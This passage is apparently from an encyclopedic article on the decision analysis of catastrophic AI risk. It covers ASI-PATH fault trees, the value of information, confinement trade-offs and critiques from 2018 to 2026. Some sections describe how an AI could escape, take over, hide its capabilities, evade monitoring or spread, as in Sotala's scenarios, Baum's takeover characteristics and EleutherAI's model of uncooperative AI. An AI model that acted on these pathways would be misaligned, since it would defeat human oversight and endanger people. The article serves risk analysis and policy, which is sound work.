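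The same kind of dependence exists between whole catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting catastrophes*, show that even if preventing each of several catastrophes on its own would be worth the cost, society should not necessarily prevent them all.

Cost-effectiveness analysis still leaves part of the valuation problem, because the chapter counts the lost benefits of ASI as a cost of relinquishment and an analyst has to put a price on them. The $20 billion above could cover only enforcement. If an ASI that solved society's problems would be worth as much as preventing extinction, the lost benefits could be far larger than that, and the cost estimate would have the same wide range of values.

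Nor can the method tell a government how much to spend in total. For that, somebody has to price the outcome, as Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, does. If *s* is the share of GDP that society should spend on reducing the risk, then in his model

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

Jones values an American life at $10 million, which is about 180 times a person's yearly consumption. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that 1 percent more spending reduces it by at least 0.01 percent of its size. Multiplying these figures gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP. Across a wide range of simulations, the best amount averaged above 8 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. In some simulations, where the risk was low and spending did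 little to reduce it, the best amount was zero. Jones's method therefore also needs an estimate of how much spending reduces the risk, which is the hardest figure to find for cost-effectiveness analysis.

### What information is worth

Since so many of these figures are uncertain, a decision maker might do better to pay for research on the risk before choosing a policy. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) measures how much better a decision would be, on average, if an uncertainty were removed first. Let *v*ᵢ be the amount by which option *i* reduces the risk, which depends on facts nobody knows yet. Then

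EVPI = E[maxᵢ *v*ᵢ] − maxᵢ E[*v*ᵢ],

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. On the left, the decision maker learns the facts and then picks the best option. On the right, the decision maker has to pick the option with the best average.

Suppose option A reduces the risk by 4 points with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, while option B always reduces it by 1.5 points. Without more information, A is the better choice, with an average reduction of 2 points. Someone who knew in advance whether A would work could choose A when it would and B when it wouldn't, for an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75 points, which is 0.75 points more than without that knowledge.

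Uncertainty about whether A works matters here only because finding out could change the choice between A and B. If B did not exist, A would be worth trying anyway, at least if trying it had no downside, so there would be no value in finding out whether it works.

EVPI is an upper limit on the value of a study, because no study can do better than perfect information. A study that is right about A 80 percent of the time would be worth 0.35 points, less than half the maximum. One that is right 60 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the decision maker would choose A whatever the study found. Even after a discouraging result, A would have a 40 percent chance of working and an average of 1.6 points, slightly more than B.

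In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues apply a related idea to forecasts about AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. They then estimated how informative each question is about whether AI will cause human extinction.

### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

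To compare research with other ways of spending money, an analyst needs its value in dollars. The usual approach prices the lives saved, which brings back the valuation problem. Barrett instead asks how much a decision maker could pay for research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as before. Let *c*₀ be the cost of the option that looks best before the research and *r*₀ the reduction it should bring, and let *c*₁ and *r*₁ be the corresponding figures after the research. The research is worth

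*c*₀ × (*r*₁ ÷ *r*₀) − *c*₁.

If options A and B each cost $10 billion, perfect information about A is worth 10 × (2.75 ÷ 2) − 10, or $3.75 billion. At that price the decision maker pays $13.75 billion for 2.75 points, the same rate as $10 billion for 2 points.

Barrett's example covers three dangers: asteroids that telescopes can easily see, dark comets that they may miss until it is too late, and nuclear war. He considers two measures. Tracking asteroids and pushing dangerous ones off course would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, but would help only against the visible asteroids. A year's supply of food for humanity would help against all three dangers, but would cost about $1,800 billion, based on 7 billion people and the 70 cents a day that the world's poorest people spend on food. Where a measure helps, he assumes it cuts the probability of global catastrophe by 10 to 90 percent.

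| Dangers in the analysis | Tracking: cut in yearly risk per $1 billion | Food: cut in yearly risk per $1 billion | Probability that food is the more cost-effective | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 40 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 0.001 | $400 million |
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | 40 in a billion | 100 in a billion | 0.8 | $2 billion |

Including nuclear war reverses the ranking, even though the asteroids, the comets and the costs are unchanged. A study of ASI alone could similarly misrank any measure that also protects against other disasters.

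Barrett calls the example highly idealized, and some of its inputs are debatable. He assumes that the yearly probability of nuclear war is at most 0.001, but his 2013 study with Baum and Hostetler had a median of 0.009 for mistaken launches by the United States and Russia alone. Not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, which may explain part of the gap. A higher probability would strengthen the case for the food supply.

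The dollar values in the last column are less reliable than the change in ranking. To derive his formula, Barrett treats the average of a ratio as equal to the ratio of the averages, which is generally wrong. His description of the simulation suggests that he calculated the ratio separately for each simulated case. That method would fail with options A and B, because A achieves nothing in half the cases and the calculation would divide by zero.

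### When confinement backfires

A measure can also reduce one part of the risk and increase another. Baum and colleagues give the example of confinement, which isolates an AI so that it is less able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But isolation could also limit the AI's opportunities to learn human values by observing people's decisions and ethical reflections and by getting guidance from human trainers. Barrett and Baum had already noted in the ASI-PATH paper that confinement does not necessarily increase safety.

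Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about this too. Bostrom proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, with one carefully checked channel to the outside world. Goertzel criticised the proposal and argued that an AI that interacts more with human minds while it modifies itself is less likely to develop in an undesirable direction.

Baum and colleagues did not estimate how the two effects change with the strength of confinement, but their earlier figures show what is at stake. Suppose that strict confinement lowers the probability that containment fails by 0.10, raises the probability that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe by 0.15, with a maximum of 1, and does not affect the probability that the AI fails to make its own goals safe. The table applies these invented changes to each set of estimates, with the three probabilities in the same order:

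| Estimates | Risk without confinement | Risk with confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted figures | 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 = 0.254 | 0.41 × 0.70 × 0.905 = 0.260 |
| Bostrom's positions | 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513 | 0.50 × 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
| Goertzel's positions | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.100 | 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.110 |

Confinement slightly increases the risk on the weighted figures and on Goertzel's, but reduces it on Bostrom's. Bostrom fears that humans will probably fail to give the AI safe goals anyway, so confinement can't lower the chance of success by much. On his figures, confinement that lowers the probability of containment failure by 0.10 reduces the risk even if it makes safe goals impossible. Goertzel thinks humans have a good chance of success, which confinement could lower by more. Each man's advice about confinement therefore fits his view of how hard it is to teach an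 AI human values.

With the weighted figures, confinement reduces the risk as long as the probability of failing to make the goals safe stays below 0.51 × 0.55 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.68. Baum and colleagues suggest keeping this probability low by putting a large dataset of human decisions and ethical reflections inside the confinement. If the dataset limited the increase to 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.60, the total risk would fall to about 0.22.

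### Deciding without firm numbers

Nobody knows the true values in these examples, but Barrett and Baum think the work can be useful before analysts find them all. They want researchers to build a single model of the most important risk factors, at a manageable level of detail, while accepting that no model can answer every question. They argue that the most useful results are often the insights and better communication that come from building the model with people from different fields, rather than the final numbers. The confinement example supports this view, since it shows that researchers should investigate how well an isolated AI could learn human values.

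Analysis can also separate technical disagreements from disagreements about values. People who argue about relinquishment may disagree about how well it would work or about how much the lost benefits of ASI matter. Research could help settle the first disagreement but could not settle the second alone. On its web page *Risk & Decision Analysis*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is more cautious about numbers than the chapter's examples of uniform distributions and expert guesses might suggest. It describes its approach as between quantifying everything and refusing to quantify anything very uncertain, and says it will quantify a risk only with "a sufficiently rigorous basis for doing so".

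Barrett and Baum also warn that some research on ASI could increase the risk. They advise researchers to keep information out of general publication if it is not obvious, is not easily available elsewhere, and would help people who mean harm or who could easily cause it by accident. They say researchers should still describe their methods in enough detail for others to check and use them. Government work on sensitive security matters typically follows similar rules, and academic researchers were increasingly adopting them.

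## Criticism, later models and present-day AI, 2018 to 2026

### One chain or several routes

In ASI-PATH, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Kaj Sotala argued that the risk is instead disjunctive, meaning that several routes could lead to disaster and any one of them would be enough. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, objects that most discussion follows a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. People who concentrate on that story may miss others, and they invite the fair criticism that the story depends on many specific details.

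Sotala changes almost every step of the story. An AI might not need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape, because its developers could release it for profit, out of principle or because they trusted it. An AI that officially only gave advice could control a company if nobody dared to ignore the advice. An AI could also do terrible harm without a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which he takes to mean at least ten million deaths.

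He also considers several AIs at once. If two AIs could each take over the world given enough time, each has a reason to act early in case the other moves first. An AI might therefore attack even when its chances are poor, because waiting would make them worse.

Sotala does not name Barrett and Baum in this summary of his work, and they do not appear to have replied to him directly. Their models already cover some of the routes he describes. ASI-PATH includes an ASI that its developers never try to contain, and the 2017 chapter adds ASI that humans build directly. Neither model covers an AI that causes a catastrophe without becoming superintelligent, or a gradual transfer of power to many AIs.

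An analyst could add the missing routes with an OR gate at the top of the tree. If the routes are independent and route *k* has probability *p*ₖ, the total probability is

*P* = 1 − Πₖ (1 − *p*ₖ).

Suppose the ASI-PATH route has a probability of 1.6 percent, from six conditions at 0.5 each, and three other routes have 5 percent each. If the routes are independent, the total is 15.6 percent. Better confinement that halved the probability of the ASI-PATH route would lower the total only to 14.9 percent, so a model with just that route would greatly exaggerate how much of the danger confinement removes. The gradual route is harder to add, because a fault tree works back from a definite event and there may be no moment when humans lose control.

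### Rating the methods

Other researchers asked whether fault trees were a good way to estimate such risks. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2024, first appeared in 2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox examined 67 published estimates of existential risk from 13 kinds of hazard. They informally rated each method on rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily small research groups can apply it) and utility (how useful its results are for policy and communication).

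| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an established scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |
| Bayesian network | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Averaging expert opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple "toy" model | Low | Low | High | Low |

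A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event has a separate probability for every combination of its causes. It can therefore represent a connection that ASI-PATH leaves out, which is that an early seed AI is easier to contain but gives people less time to make its goals safe. Suppose an early and a late seed AI are equally likely. If it comes early, containment fails with probability 0.2 and attempts to make the goals safe fail with probability 0.9. If it comes late, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. A fault tree that uses the averages gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 that both fail. A network gives 0.18 for the early case and 0.24 for the late one, for an average of 0.21. However, the network requires four failure probabilities instead of two, and the number grows quickly as the diagram gets more connections.

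Baum replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020) that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use. The ratings fit this well, with established models at one end and toy models at the other. He also split the probability of an existential catastrophe into the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and the probability that the event is severe enough to destroy civilization. To estimate the second, an analyst must decide how much harm counts, which Barrett and Baum had deliberately left open in ASI-PATH.

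Baum added that decision makers only sometimes need to know the probability. If two measures cost the same, and one would halve a risk while the other would cut it by a tenth, the first is clearly better whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. He wanted analysts to support real decisions instead of treating quantification as an academic exercise.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. In their original review, for example, they noted that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain their own estimates are, yet few of the people who had published estimates of existential risk reported doing such training. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much improvement was possible with little effort.

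### Baum's assessment of language models

By 2024, large language models (LLMs), existing AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and produce text in reply to users, had led some people to fear an imminent AI takeover. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) considered two scenarios. In one, a single AI rapidly gains enormous capabilities and takes over the world. In the other, people gradually hand the economy and critical infrastructure to many connected AIs, until humans can't manage without the AIs, which no longer need them.

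The gradual scenario is close to one of Sotala's. Baum also stopped using superintelligence as a milestone and instead listed seven characteristics that AI might need for a takeover catastrophe. He drew the list mainly from Bostrom and compared it with the AI models of the time. He warned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

| Characteristic | What it means | What Baum found in 2024 |
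|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own cognitive abilities | Some success in narrow areas, such as training on coding problems that models had written |
| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals despite intelligent opposition | Poor performance on basic planning |
| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Some ability to deceive |
| Hacking | Exploiting security flaws despite human opposition | Useful tools for people, but not independent attackers |
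| Technology research | Creating technologies to overcome humans | Useful tools for scientists, but prone to fabrication |
| Economic productivity | Earning resources or replacing human workers | Productivity gains, but uncertain business models |
| Dangerous goals | Pursuing goals that would lead to a takeover and a catastrophe | Unresolved |

The first six determine whether AI could take over, and the seventh determines whether it would do so with catastrophic results. Baum's formula for the risk is

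*R* = *P*ₜ(C1…C6) × *P*ₖ(C7),

where *P*ₜ is the probability that AI is able to take over and *P*ₖ is the probability of catastrophe given that ability. This keeps the division in ASI-PATH between gaining power and using it disastrously, but it replaces the six multiplied conditions with two. Baum did not say how the six capabilities combine, because they help one another. Skill at manipulation makes hacking easier, for example, and profits can pay for research.

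*P*ₖ applies only to AI that is able to take over, so an analyst who estimated it from the harmless models of 2024 would make it too low. One reason for hope was that LLMs might only recognise patterns in text and not understand the world, in which case they might never try to seize resources. But a model with so little understanding probably couldn't take over. A model that could would have to understand the world much better, so its goals might be dangerous.

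Baum put no number on *P*ₜ but judged it low, perhaps very low. He gave most weight to strategizing, which he considered arguably the most important capability for a takeover. In one test he cited, researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed. GPT-4 failed, offering "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".

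He set *P*ₜ above zero because models might have undiscovered capabilities or be hiding what they could do, or a takeover might require less than he assumed. He advised governments to watch for growth in the capabilities he had listed and, if they saw it, to consider stronger measures, such as halting further development. Until then, he thought extreme measures were probably unjustified. A worldwide ban backed by air strikes on data centres, for instance, could increase the risk of nuclear war.

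### Checking the warning signs in 2026

Baum wrote that it would be "a much bigger concern" if existing LLMs did most of the cutting-edge work on new ones. In 2024 companies drove progress mainly by investing in computing power, hardware and software. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. The development Baum warned about had therefore happened in programming and partly in research. This weakens his description of LLMs as mere tools for human scientists, although helping to build better AI is much less than inventing technologies to overcome humanity.

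For hacking, the warning sign would be AI that acts independently. Baum worried more about AI that hacks for its own purposes, to escape restrictions or seize resources, than about people using AI as a tool in cyberattacks. More AI-assisted attacks would therefore not, on their own, show that a takeover was closer.

Baum's finding on strategizing is out of date. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires much more planning than reversing a sentence. This does not prove that they could outmanoeuvre determined human opponents for months, but nobody can still rely on the large gaps of 2024. By Baum's rule, the case for stronger measures has grown.

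In July 2026, Baum (2026) still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, but wrote on his website of "some worrying uncertainty". In 2025 he had based his scepticism on the theory that LLMs work as "bags of heuristics", or collections of rules of thumb. The work LLMs now do makes this less reassuring, because a large enough collection of rules could be dangerous whether or not it amounts to understanding. Baum also published a commentary in April 2026 on the past year's mixed progress and a strategy suited to the difficult politics of the United States, and another in July on recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the American policy response.

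### New models of the pathways

Other researchers have since taken up much of what Barrett and Baum proposed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend nearly the same tools as the 2017 chapter, including fault trees, event trees and structured expert elicitation. They complain that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. A high score on a hacking test is one input to a risk estimate, which must also account for who would use the model, against which targets, and how much harm would follow.

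Touzet and colleagues also suggest how governments could use the results. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the estimates with a limit set in advance. That limit would give cost-effectiveness analysis the fixed objective it needs, though somebody would still have to choose the limit.

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites ASI-PATH and includes flowcharts for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Much like ASI-PATH, each flowchart runs from a hazard to a harm and marks places where people could intervene, but it doesn't include probabilities.

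The two kinds of loss of control call for different measures. In the sudden case, a superintelligent AI builds weapons and kills everyone, so most of the useful measures come early, such as halting development when AI becomes too good at AI research. In the gradual case, AI replaces human workers until people cannot support themselves. Few people would want to stop the useful AI that starts this process, so most of the measures come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. A model that includes only the sudden case would leave out these later measures, which supports Sotala's criticism.

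*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, presents a model with a similar purpose to Barrett and Baum's project but does not mention them. The model describes a contest between cooperative AI labour and uncooperative AI labour that tries to evade detection and grow. Humans and cooperative AIs accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which EleutherAI calls leakage. They also develop monitoring to find and fix uncooperative AI, which develops ways to hide and may learn to spread by itself.

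A much simpler version shows why spreading matters. Suppose leakage adds 2 units of uncooperative labour a year and monitoring removes half of the existing stock. If uncooperative AI cannot spread by itself, the stock settles at 4 units. If the stock grows by 50 percent each year before the removal, it settles at 8. If it doubles each year, the doubling cancels out the removal and the stock rises without limit. A fault tree has no such feedback, so it cannot show how a small change in one rate can make a stable stock grow out of control.

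With EleutherAI's best guesses, about 25 percent of AI labour is uncooperative in the end, and small changes can lead to a full takeover in the model. The 25 percent is a share of labour, not a probability of catastrophe. EleutherAI wants to use the model to compare policies such as more spending on safety, slower development and legal liability, as Barrett and Baum hoped to do with ASI-PATH. It also recommends keeping old AI models and retesting them with better tools to estimate how much misbehaviour current tests miss. That could provide some of the data Barrett and Baum lacked.

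### Asking experts about policies

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, compared policies for the research organisation RAND using a Delphi study, a form of expert elicitation in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their views. Beard and colleagues had recommended wider use of this method. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. Their summary does not mention Barrett and Baum, though the study resembles the comparison of policies in the 2017 chapter.

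The experts found the desirability and feasibility of most categories uncertain, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They favoured incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, and ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

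These rankings weight each measure's effect by its chance of adoption, so the measure that would reduce the risk most if governments adopted it may not rank first. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the risk by 4 percentage points but have a 10 percent chance of adoption, while voluntary standards would cut it by 1 point and have a 60 percent chance. The expected reductions are 0.4 and 0.6 points, so voluntary standards rank higher.

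Experts may also be better able to judge a policy's prospects than the probability of a takeover. Barrett and Baum had recommended expert elicitation to estimate the probabilities in their model, but by 2024 Baum was advising caution. He thought perhaps nobody had an expert understanding of how likely LLMs were to cause a catastrophe, so a survey might not be worth conducting.

### Company reviews and safety cases

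AI companies now do work partly similar to that of ASI-PATH's review boards. Chin notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others generally include tests for certain capabilities that could lead to harm.

The main difference is timing. Barrett and Baum had review boards oversee the creation of a seed AI, so a board could act before the dangerous system existed. A company can test a model only after at least partly training it, and a hard takeoff could happen before the tests are finished. A company's rules also apply only to that company, while a national board could cover every project in its country.

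Researchers at universities and AI companies have also been developing safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues warn that these cannot replace risk models, because safety cases do not aim to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. For example, a developer could argue convincingly that a model cannot escape its confinement without considering that customers might hand it control of their businesses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find more generally that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

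### Advice for officials or for citizens

The methods in the 2017 chapter are meant for those who can act on the results, such as governments, companies and funders. In July 2026, Baum questioned this approach, including his own part in it. He argued that experts who give politically neutral advice directly to officials cut ordinary citizens out of policymaking and fail to build the political strength that people need when officials go wrong.

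He now wants experts to help citizens organise. His examples include the American campaigns for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War, and climate campaigners who failed with an insider strategy in the 2010s but succeeded after involving the public. He admits that public pressure can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power, in which he says people misjudged the relative risks of energy sources. He therefore still sees a role for technical analysis in informing what citizens campaign for.

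An analyst using the chapter's method should therefore not treat political feasibility as fixed. If a public campaign raised the chance of mandatory audits from 10 to 20 percent in the example above, the expected reduction in risk from audits would double to 0.8 points and exceed that from voluntary standards.
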